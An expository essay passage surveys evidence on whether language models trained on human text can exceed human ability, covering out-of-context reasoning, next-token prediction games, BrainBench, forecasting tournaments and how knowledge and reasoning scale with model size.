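Sometimes the clues are too many and too small for anyone to list as separate steps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could absorb such clues during training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between known cities and a place labelled City 50337. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single statement revealed which city it was, but together they pointed to Paris. They did the same with four other cities.

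They then asked the models what City 50337 was, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. The models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had learned to pick a typical food of the unknown place, giving the right one an average probability of 57%, even when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

Other tests required a model to add up very weak evidence. In one, it learned to predict the flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The researchers could tell which coin a model had learned from by the probabilities it later gave for the coin's bias, in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and in all 8 with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 could also write Python definitions of functions such as x + 14 after training only on individual input-output pairs.

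This is a small example of what janus had in mind, since the answer was in the training text as a whole but in none of its parts. But the models struggled with more complicated functions, and when they had to apply one learned function after another, they beat the baseline by only 6%. When the training examples mixed two unnamed functions, the models identified them better than chance but still poorly. Results also varied between training runs and with the wording of the prompt. The training sets contained only clues, whereas ordinary pretraining text is full of irrelevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the greater variety of pretraining text could also help.

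Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, offer a less impressive explanation. They repeated the city and function tests with Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters, and found that fine-tuning often amounted to adding nearly the same list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. Training only such a vector worked about as well. They suggest that the model already has a concept such as Tokyo, and that fine-tuning merely pushes its activity towards that concept whenever the code name appears. The effect was also fragile, since Gemma answered almost none of the test questions about cities and functions when fine-tuning adjusted every layer of the network.

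If that explanation is right, these experiments show a model matching clues to something it had already learned. Reeves's example of an unknown disease would require more than matching, because no existing concept would fit the case histories. The function tests go slightly further than the city tests, because the models learned some functions that are probably rare in ordinary text, such as x + 883. But they had already learned addition itself.

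Later experiments with different kinds of clue had similarly mixed results. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned descriptions of invented chatbots and could then infer which one had produced a set of examples, but only for some behaviours. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a finding by Betley and colleagues that training a model to give bird names from the 19th century made it behave in general as if it came from that century. The model had picked up what the examples had in common, but this too was something it already knew about.

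### Different assumptions and unspoken judgement

Cunningham describes two further ways an imitator could surpass people, and neither requires more than one writer. One is that a computer may extrapolate better from the same records because it starts with different assumptions, or priors. For example, a person with a few measurements of a quantity that rises and falls regularly might fill each gap with the nearest measurement. A program that readily fits cycles would do better, but it could do worse on data without cycles.

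Research going back to the 1950s, cited by Cunningham, suggests that a computer's assumptions can be better than a person's. In these studies, simple statistical programs learned to predict from new data better than people did, and made better clinical judgements than experts when there were only a few cues to weigh. But those programs had more cases than cues to learn from, whereas language has vastly more features.

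A model could also use tacit knowledge in ways that people can't, as in the earlier example of the newspaper editor's headlines. In Cunningham's formal version, a person has one set of weights for judging examples and a less accurate set for explaining those judgements. Suppose the editor believes that three features improve a headline, with weights 5, 2 and 1, and so uses all three. If the editor's actual reactions follow the weights 5, −2 and 1, and each feature counts as +1 when present and −1 when absent, that headline scores 4, while one without the second feature scores 8. A program that had learned the actual weights from the editor's past choices could score all eight combinations and pick the best.

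The search in this example is a separate step, because a model that only imitated the editor's headlines would keep using all three features. Cunningham cites work by Stiennon and colleagues in which a model learned from people's judgements of summaries instead of from summaries people wrote. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. Cunningham cautions that the human writers may not have been trying to meet the standards the judges applied. Even if they were, the result would show what preference training can do with human judgement, not what next-token prediction does alone.

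In 2023, Cunningham wrote that the evidence was unclear for all five of his mechanisms, which also include averaging out noise. He had not found a clear-cut question that a language model could answer accurately and no person could. In the experiments with invented facts, models have since answered questions that none of the simulated writers could, but those writers knew only what the researchers gave them. These results support the claim that a model can beat the best individual, and sometimes every individual on the same question.

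They don't show a model working out a new way to solve problems. The simulated writers had already demonstrated how to chain two facts, just as the reader of Dora's and Emil's records already knew how to combine the weights. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't capture what they call skill discovery.

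## Tests of models against people at prediction

Other studies have compared models with real people, instead of simulated writers, at predicting text, experimental results, facts about an author and future events. The comparison is fair only if the model didn't see the answers in training, so most of the researchers either looked for signs that it had or chose questions whose answers it couldn't have seen.

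### Next tokens

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared people and models at the task models are pretrained on. They recruited 60 people from their laboratory and a Facebook group to play an online game. Each player saw part of a web page, guessed the next token, learned the right answer and moved on to the following token.

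The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

Part of the gap may come from the players' unfamiliarity with tokens, because it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. Leakage of the test text into the training data is unlikely to explain the gap, because GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, predicted 57.9% of tokens correctly in a sample of its training text and 58.0% in similar text that its developers had held back.

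A second game estimated people's loss. Nobody can state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so 54 people saw two candidates, the real next token and one generated by a small version of GPT-2, and said how likely each was to be the real one. Their answers give ratios, from which the researchers could estimate probabilities. If someone thinks "tea" is twice as likely as "coffee" and four times as likely as "water", and nothing else is possible, then they give "tea" a probability of

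1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 57%

People's estimated loss was higher than that of the small GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the first game because it covers only 120 passages, some players found the scoring confusing, and the method penalises people who know what is likely but express it badly as a percentage.

These small models still wrote much less coherently than people. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including differences that don't affect whether the text makes sense. Prediction also rewards very broad knowledge. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* suggests that this may partly explain why the models beat people at prediction, and adds that a model can do so and still be poor at planning.

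An average over all tokens can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one token in 20 can be predicted only by following an argument. A model that gets 20% of those tokens and 60% of the others gets 58% right overall. A reader who gets 80% of those tokens and 30% of the others gets 32.5% right overall. The reader would lose the game despite understanding the text far better.

Models passed human level at next-token prediction while they were still much worse than people at most other tasks, and then kept improving at those tasks. So if there is a soft ceiling, where progress slows near human ability, the reason can't be that the loss has reached a human level.

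### Results of neuroscience experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could predict scientific findings. Its test, BrainBench, contains 200 pairs of abstracts based on 2023 papers in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each pair consists of the original abstract and a version in which a neuroscientist has changed the main result, for example by turning a decrease into an increase, but kept the background and methods. People chose the version they thought was real. The researchers counted the version with the lower average loss as the model's choice.

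The models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Guessing would give 50%. Counting only the people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on each question raised the human score to 66.2%. Every model beat the human average, including models with 7 billion parameters. Predicting a result correctly reduces a model's loss very little, as the earlier calculation for a drug trial showed, but these models had evidently learned something about predicting results anyway.

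Luo and colleagues checked for leakage in three ways:

- They looked for abstracts that were hard for an ordinary compression program to shrink but unusually easy for a model to predict, which is a sign of memorisation. They found none.
- They compared abstracts from early and late 2023, since early ones were more likely to have appeared in the training text as drafts. The models did no better on the early ones.
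- They trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts. It also beat the experts.

The main weakness of this test is that scientists write abstracts after they know the results. They may describe the background in a way that hints at the finding, and a model could use those hints. The models' accuracy fell sharply when they were given only the sentences that differed. This makes it unlikely that they were just detecting awkward edits, but they could still have been either predicting the results or responding to how the abstract was framed.

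*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench. This makes sense because a passage has the same probability whether one computes it from the first token or the last, so a perfect model would make the same choices in both directions. BrainBench measures how well a result fits the rest of the abstract, and a model that starts from the conclusion can judge this without forecasting the result from the methods. This task is related to predicting the result before the experiment, but is probably easier.

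### Results of social-science experiments

In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to forecast experimental results by imitating participants. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as many different imagined participants would, and compared its average answers between the experimental conditions. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

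A revised version, published in *Nature* in July 2026, found that GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. To check for leakage, the researchers looked separately at experiments that had not been published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff, and the correlation remained high.

Forecasts can correlate highly with the real effects and still be the wrong size. For example, forecasts of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with real effects of 1, 2 and 3. GPT-4 overestimated the effects by a factor of about two, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* notes that people make the same mistake. taz also reports that GPT-4 was much less accurate on 15 large studies with field experiments, although pooled expert forecasts were no better there. Combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's worked better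 than using either alone, so each contained information that the other lacked.

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the results of 276 field experiments from the economics literature. That figure alone doesn't show whether people would have done better.

### Facts about an author

A model can predict a text better if it can work out who wrote it. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could infer personal attributes such as income, location and sex from Reddit comments. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the test used 520 hand-labelled profiles, and GPT-4's first guess matched the label 84.6% of the time. The best model's first three guesses included the correct label up to 95% of the time. The models needed about 1/100 of the money and 1/240 of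 the time that people did.

This is good evidence that models are faster and cheaper, but it can't show that they are more accurate. The human labels are the answer key, so the test would mark a model wrong for detecting something the labellers had missed. The labels were new, so leakage is a smaller concern for them than for the comments, since a model could have been trained on other posts by the same people.

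*A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) replaces real users with synthetic ones. This protects people's privacy and avoids testing models on old comments that may have been in their training text. But success on synthetic users doesn't show that a model infers real strangers' personal attributes better than people do.

### Future events

Forecasting tournaments largely avoid leakage because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. The most demanding human comparison is with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in these tournaments.

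The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a regularly updated test. Some of its questions come from data such as economic statistics and share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting websites. It scores forecasts with a version of the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute reported that superforecasters scored 0.017 points better than the best models and projected that models would catch up in November 2026.

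Models seem to have caught up sooner. In July 2026, the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the superforecasters' median forecast. If the two were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also close enough to count as level.

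However, the superforecasters last took part in 2024 and had answered no questions in common with the newest models. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which the institute says becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

On market questions, a system can also do well by copying the current market price, which combines many people's forecasts. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and concluded that leading models' forecasts added almost no information to the price. It found that superforecasters added at least ten times as much, but it had human forecasts from only one round.

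Two months later, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that this was the first time an AI system had won. Luck can strongly affect the results of a single season. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a competing AI company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches and warns against treating them as strict head-to-head contests.

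The Hindustan Times also mentions a developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months. The gain could reflect forecasts better than the market's, but news outlets seldom report on traders who lose money.

AI systems may also be weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, says the institute found them significantly worse at such questions about a year earlier. Experts it consulted thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters.

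### What pretraining contributes

The next-token game and BrainBench come closest to testing pretraining alone, because the models had no search tools and didn't write out any reasoning. On BrainBench, base models did better than versions of the same models trained for conversation. Further training on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers raised one model's score by 3 percentage points. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports a score of 86% for a specialised model.

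The forecasting systems include much more than a single language model. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. Some companies add paywalled data. The Hindustan Times describes another method, in which developers give a system only the information available before a past event, compare its forecast with what happened and adjust its instructions. People can't practice this way on events they remember.

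Metaculus (2026), the company that runs the cup, also tests major models with one standard prompt. In February 2026, it reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. The Forecasting Research Institute had measured an improvement of 0.015 points in a year, so six months would correspond to roughly 0.0075 points, less than half of the earlier gap to superforecasters. Most of the recent progress therefore seems to come from better general models. But those models have also had extensive post-training, so pretraining can't account for all of the progress.

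*Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that the systems' main advantage is the amount of research they can do, and that their judgement is generally worse than people's. A system can do research in half an hour that would take the paper's author a week. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question. A person with enough time and a translator could have found the same information, so this kind of advantage is weak evidence that a model contains knowledge people lack.

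### Which benchmarks the results meet

The table applies the first three of Cunningham's benchmarks to these tests.

| Test | Average individual | Averaged answer | Best individual overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next tokens | Better | Unclear | Better |
| BrainBench | Better | Unclear | Unclear |
| Survey experiments | Probably better | About equal | Unclear |
| Personal attributes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
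| ForecastBench | Probably better | About equal | Unclear |
| Metaculus Cup | Better | Unclear | Better, in one season |

For ForecastBench, the averaged answer is the median of the superforecasters' forecasts, which is much harder to beat than the average of ordinary people's forecasts. In the next-token game, the best individual is the best of only 60 players, who each read different passages.

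None of these results meets the fourth benchmark, the best individual on each question. This benchmark is extremely hard to meet when there are only two possible answers. If five neuroscientists each had a 63% chance of choosing the real abstract, and their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right on more than 99% of questions.

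## Knowledge and reasoning in larger pretraining runs

A model can predict text better than people because it knows more, reasons better, or both. If larger pretraining runs mainly add facts, models could keep gaining knowledge without getting much better at reasoning. That pattern would look like a limit on reasoning caused by imitating human text, but it could also have other causes.

### How to tell knowledge from reasoning

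Knowledge here means recalling facts stated in the training text. A researcher can measure it by asking questions, such as when a particular bridge opened, without supplying any documents. Reasoning means working out an answer that isn't in the training text through steps that each need the result of the one before. One possible measure is the number of steps a model can complete correctly half the time.

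That number depends heavily on how reliable each step is. If errors are independent and permanent, as in LeCun's formula, a model that gets 90% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 7 steps in a row, while a model that gets 99% right has the same chance of completing about 69. A larger model could therefore reason much further than a smaller one, even if they seem almost equally good at single steps.

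The evidence on reasoning is less direct than the evidence on knowledge. Most benchmarks report the share of problems solved, not the number of reasoning steps, and many problems require both knowledge and reasoning. For example, a competition problem may depend on a theorem that the model has to remember.

### What it takes to store a fact

In a 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model can store of the information that, like birthdays, follows no pattern. They trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, choosing each person's details at random from 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and 2 pronouns. Storing one person's details takes about

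log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 48 bits

With enough training, models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, or the details of about 290 million such people if it stored nothing else. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, but they estimated the number of words in those sources and only guessed at the number of bits.

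The models needed to see each fact about 1,000 times to store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, the models' capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts they had seen 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 for facts they had seen 1,000 times. Web text contains a lot of junk and mentions most facts rarely, so a model trained on it probably stores far less than 2 bits per parameter.

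*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026, a different Li) tested real models with 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. The 93 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of percentage points to the score. Li's explanation is that a few facts appear very often in text and a great many appear rarely, so reaching the next level of obscurity takes many times more storage.

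Li also found that newer models knew no more than older models of the same size, although small models had quickly caught up with older, larger ones on general benchmarks. Li infers that developers can fit reasoning skills, but not facts, into fewer parameters. However, the link between size and score was partly built into the test, because Li discarded any question that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one didn't.

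### How much reasoning fits into one token

A transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer works on the results of the layers below. A layer can also use the model's internal results for earlier tokens, but only those produced by lower layers, so this doesn't lengthen the chain of computation. If one step of an argument takes 8 layers, a model with 80 layers can carry out at most 10 dependent steps before it has to choose a token.

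Some long calculations need fewer rounds than they seem to. For example, a network can add eight numbers in three rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs until one total remains. Other calculations have no known shortcut of this kind.

Larger models have more layers, but their number grows much more slowly than the parameter count. The parameter count is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of their width, so doubling both makes a model eight times as large. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models ranging from 40 million to 8 billion parameters, a factor of 200, while the number of layers rose only from 8 to 50.

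Writing out the steps relaxes the limit. When a model writes an intermediate result, the result goes back in at the bottom layer, so the next step can build on it. Writing a hundred tokens allows up to a hundred times as many rounds of computation as writing one. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* estimates that without written steps, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can solve half of the mathematics problems that take a typical competition entrant 3.5 minutes, although the model itself estimated the human times.

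Published text often leaves out reasoning steps. A proof may give a result after "it follows that" without deriving it, and a textbook may print only the answers to its exercises. A model that predicts such an answer straight after the question can succeed only by working through the missing steps internally. If the work takes more sequential steps than the network has layers, training can teach the model to guess well but not to do the calculation. A worked solution is easier to learn from because each line is a short step from the one before.

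*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) gives some evidence that the choice of text matters. It compared a model pretrained with a large, varied collection of reasoning examples to one pretrained with a smaller, less varied collection. The first model's average score was 9.09 percentage points higher, with the greatest gains in mathematics, science and code. The 2026 part of *Physics of Language Models* recommends including such examples from early in pretraining, because a short period of post-training could not supply skills that the base model lacked.

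### The compositionality gap

The simplest test of dependent steps is a question that combines two facts. In 2022, Press and colleagues asked the GPT-3 models two-step questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects, and asked about each step separately. They called the share of questions that a model gets wrong despite answering both steps correctly on their own the "compositionality gap". The gap did not shrink as the models got larger.

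A model's score on two-step questions can rise while the gap stays the same. Suppose a small model knows both facts for 200 of 1,000 questions and combines them correctly for 120 of those. A larger model knows both facts for 500 questions and combines them correctly for 300. The score rises from 12% to 30%, but the gap is 40% in both cases, so the larger model does better only because it knows more facts.

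*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed that newer models, including versions of Llama 3 and OLMo 2, also have a gap. Its tasks included finding the birth year of a book's author, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The arithmetic task is useful because it doesn't depend on recalling an obscure fact.

These networks have dozens of layers, so a shortage of layers can't easily explain why they fail at two-step reasoning. The earlier experiments on joining facts suggest that the way training stores facts is a more likely cause.

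### Experiments on model size

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) studied what size contributes by setting a growing share of the parameters to zero in four models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. They recorded how much they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

The limit was 30% to 40% of the parameters on questions that the models had to answer from memory. It was 50% to 60% when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and 70% when the passage contained a made-up answer that the models had to use instead of the one they remembered. In another set of tests, the models had to use 32 examples in the prompt to learn a rule for sorting lists of four numbers, and the limit was 60% to 70%.

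Models that were small from the start showed the same pattern. Jin and colleagues compared models from the OPT family, which Meta had trained on equal amounts of text. Replacing the 30-billion-parameter model with the 13-billion one lowered accuracy on memory questions by more than 5%. When the researchers supplied the passage, even the 6.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed within 5% of the largest model's.

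This is good evidence that recalling facts takes more parameters than using information in the prompt. It is weaker evidence about long chains of reasoning, because finding a sentence or sorting a list of numbers takes few steps that depend on earlier ones. Removing parameters also left the number of layers unchanged, so the models could still carry out as many steps in a row as before.

Roberts and colleagues instead asked how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. Training takes about 6pt arithmetic operations, where p is the number of parameters and t the number of tokens. With 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, for example, a developer could train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one twice as large on half as much text.

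The researchers repeated the comparison at nine levels of computation, up to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and tested the models on 19 datasets. Larger models trained on less text did better on factual questions, while smaller models trained on more text did better on code, which the researchers used as a stand-in for reasoning. Part of the difference came from how much of the training text was factual and how much was code. But when the two made up equal shares, larger models still did better on factual questions.

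The last comparison covers only the lowest level of computation, and the researchers acknowledge that other kinds of reasoning may not behave like code. They also scored the models by the probability assigned to the right answer, which doesn't measure how many steps a model can carry out. Still, nothing in the result suggests that reasoning stops improving in larger runs. The result suggests that reasoning benefits more from extra text, while factual knowledge benefits more from extra parameters.

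Larger models reasoned worse than smaller ones in one experiment. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on three-part facts, such as "Washington, capital of, USA", and tested whether the models could infer missing facts from the others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The models had to choose from ten answers without writing out any reasoning.

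One of the collections came from a real database with 14,505 people, places and other items, and 310,116 facts. After long training, the loss on the missing facts fell and then rose as the models grew, while the loss on the training facts kept falling. The researchers attribute the rise to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples in ways that don't carry over to new ones. The larger models could match the best result if training stopped early enough.

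These models were trained on the same facts many times, while ordinary pretraining repeats most text far less. In the tests on invented facts, a typical run had 10,000 steps of 1,024 facts each, enough to cover a collection the size of the real database about 33 times. Adding more facts improved accuracy and increased the best model size, so the results don't suggest that reasoning gets worse when both the model and its training text grow.

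Wang, Tan and colleagues also estimated how many parameters a model needs for this kind of inference. They measured a collection's complexity by how unpredictable a random path through its linked facts would be. The smallest model that reached the best result had about 124 parameters for each bit of complexity, or 0.008 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure for stored facts is 250 times higher. Wang, Tan and colleagues think reasoning over facts is much harder than storing them, but caution that the two figures also measure information in different ways.

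### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and described it as its largest model so far. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), the improvement came partly from scaling up pretraining. The table compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, an earlier general model, and o3-mini, a reasoning model trained to write out its steps before answering.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
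| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |

GPT-4.5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4o on factual questions and 27 points higher on mathematics. This comparison doesn't support the view that a larger pretraining run adds only facts. The factual gain was somewhat larger as a share of the distance between GPT-4o's score and a perfect score, at 39% compared with 30% for mathematics.

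o3-mini answered fewer than half as many factual questions correctly as GPT-4o but solved more than nine times as many of the mathematics problems. Training a model to reason in writing raised mathematics scores much more than the larger pretraining run did.

One release can't show how much of the gain came from pretraining, because OpenAI also changed the architecture, the optimisation methods and the post-training, which used data derived from smaller models. It did not publish the size of GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, and the two differed in more than size. The mathematics exam also took place a year before the release, so the problems and their solutions could have been in GPT-4.5's training text. A better test would compare base models of several sizes trained on the same text.

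### Larger base models in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comes closer to this. It compares base models that DeepSeek tested in the same way before any post-training. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 13 billion in V4-Flash and 49 billion in V4-Pro. The scores below also appear in the model card on Hugging Face, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

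| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | Share of the remaining distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 30.1 | 55.2 | 36% |
| FACTS Parametric (facts) | 33.9 | 62.6 | 43% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 82.8 | 85.6 | 16% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 57.4 | 64.5 | 17% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 90.8 | 92.6 | 20% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 86.9 | 87.5 | 5% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 69.5 | 76.8 | 24% |

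V4-Pro, the larger model, improved most over V4-Flash on the two harder tests of factual knowledge. It improved little on TriviaQA, probably because V4-Flash could already answer most of the questions. The gains in mathematics and code were smaller than those on the harder factual tests, and V4-Pro scored slightly below V4-Flash on two other tests of school mathematics. Several of the reasoning tests leave little room for improvement, so the difference may be larger on harder problems.

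Even factual knowledge doesn't depend only on a model's size. DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 base model has 671 billion parameters, more than twice as many as V4-Flash, but scored slightly lower on both of the harder factual tests. This doesn't fit Li's finding that factual knowledge depends on a model's size and not its date. It may be because V3.2 had room to store many more facts, so that better training text could add facts without adding parameters.

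*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later base model that roughly matched V4-Pro's knowledge while using far fewer parameters per token. DeepSeek trained it on more varied data, including images. It had the lowest loss of the three V4 models on all of DeepSeek's held-out text, but scored 61.1 on MATH, between V4-Flash and V4-Pro. A model can therefore predict text better than another and still be worse at competition mathematics.

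Comparisons across several developers' models show a similar pattern. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that within families such as Gemma and Qwen, knowledge scores rose more consistently with size than reasoning scores did. Some models with only 3 or 4 billion parameters had competitive reasoning scores. The paper describes this pattern without attributing it to size, because models in the same family can also differ in other ways.

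*GraphOmni* (2025) compared three Qwen models on problems about networks, such as finding the longest of the shortest routes between pairs of points. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters mainly made the model more reliable on easier problems. Switching to a newer 8-billion-parameter model trained for reasoning did more than the increase in size to expand the range of hard problems solved.

The most controlled evidence comes from much smaller models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes training models of ten sizes with eleven amounts of computation, then testing them on puzzles solved by a sequence of moves. At every size, more pretraining kept improving the results. It also gave the models a better start for later training on worked solutions, and that training helped larger models find a wider range of correct answers to the harder puzzles. The largest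 run used about 1/9,000 of the computation used to train Chinchilla, so the trend may not hold for models of commercial scale.

### An imitation ceiling or too little practice

Larger pretraining runs seem to add facts more reliably than they improve reasoning. An imitation ceiling would let reasoning improve steadily until it approached the level of the people who wrote the text, but the models described here fall well short of that level. Most adults can combine two facts they know, and able teenagers solve the competition problems on which GPT-4.5 scored 37%. The people who publish solutions to those problems usually get them right, so a model that reasoned as well as they do would have scored far higher.

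The benefit of writing out steps also counts against the idea that imitating human text limits a model to human ability. A model that fails a question when it must answer immediately can often answer it after writing out the steps. Its parameters and training text are the same in both cases, so the text must have taught it how to do the steps. When answering immediately, it lacked either enough computation before its first word or a way to combine the stored facts internally.

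The results with added reasoning examples suggest that the scarcity of such examples in ordinary text is another cause. The models in that study learned more mathematics and science while still training on next-token prediction. If prediction itself had been the obstacle, different text should not have helped so much. This supports a soft ceiling in the sense that training on ordinary text rewards long reasoning only weakly. However, that reward is already weak far below human level.

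None of this rules out a limit near the level of the best human reasoners, because the tests of base models are too easy to reveal one. A better test would give increasingly large base models plenty of text with worked steps, let them write out their own steps, and count how many steps that build on one another they could complete on new problems. If that number levelled off near what skilled mathematicians can do, while the models kept improving at tasks where people are weaker, an imitation ceiling would be much more plausible.

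## Discovery and learning from outcomes

Defenders of the discovery ceiling expect that a model that learns only from human text, even one that reasons as well as the best mathematicians it has read, will find nothing they missed. Many of them think machines will surpass people by learning from the results of their own actions. The best-known statement of this view comes from David Silver, then head of reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of that field.

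### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities competently, but argue that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. Their first reason is that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the text that could improve a strong model. Their second is that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside what people already understand, so existing text can't contain them.

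A shortage of good text would slow progress at whatever level models had reached, so it doesn't explain why a limit would fall near human ability. The second reason is more relevant, but a discovery can follow from a body of text that doesn't state it. Johannes Kepler, for example, relied largely on observations Tycho Brahe had already recorded to work out that planets move in ellipses.

Acting has an advantage over learning from text when nobody has recorded the relevant facts. Suppose doctors give a drug to all severely ill patients and no others, and 60% of them recover, while 90% of mildly ill patients recover without it. A model could learn both figures and still not know whether the drug helps, because no severely ill patient went without it. Someone who gave the drug to a random half of the severely ill patients would find out. A model can learn from the published results of such trials,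 but only if somebody chose to run them.

Silver and Sutton also object that in preference training, people judge a model's answers before anyone has tried them out. If the judges underrate a good strategy, the model learns to avoid it. Silver and Sutton would replace these judgements with "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened when an answer was used. For a cake recipe, the reward would come from people who had eaten the cake, not from an expert who had read the recipe.

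Silver and Sutton also worry that a model will inherit mistaken ways of thinking. A system trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and people moved beyond such explanations by testing their ideas against the world. They conclude that a system that can't do this would become an echo chamber of existing knowledge. That seems too strong, since old texts also recorded eclipses and floods that didn't fit the explanations. But a reader who can't run new tests often can't choose between rival theories.

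### Predicting people and predicting the world

Sutton made a stronger claim in Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. He said that people have a model of the world, and that language models mimic people without having such a model themselves. In his view, language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

The two kinds of prediction overlap when people write about events. On BrainBench, language models recognised real findings better than neuroscientists did. Sutton's distinction is more convincing when applied to the model's own actions. During pretraining, the model's outputs don't affect the text it receives next, so it gets no data on the consequences of its own actions.

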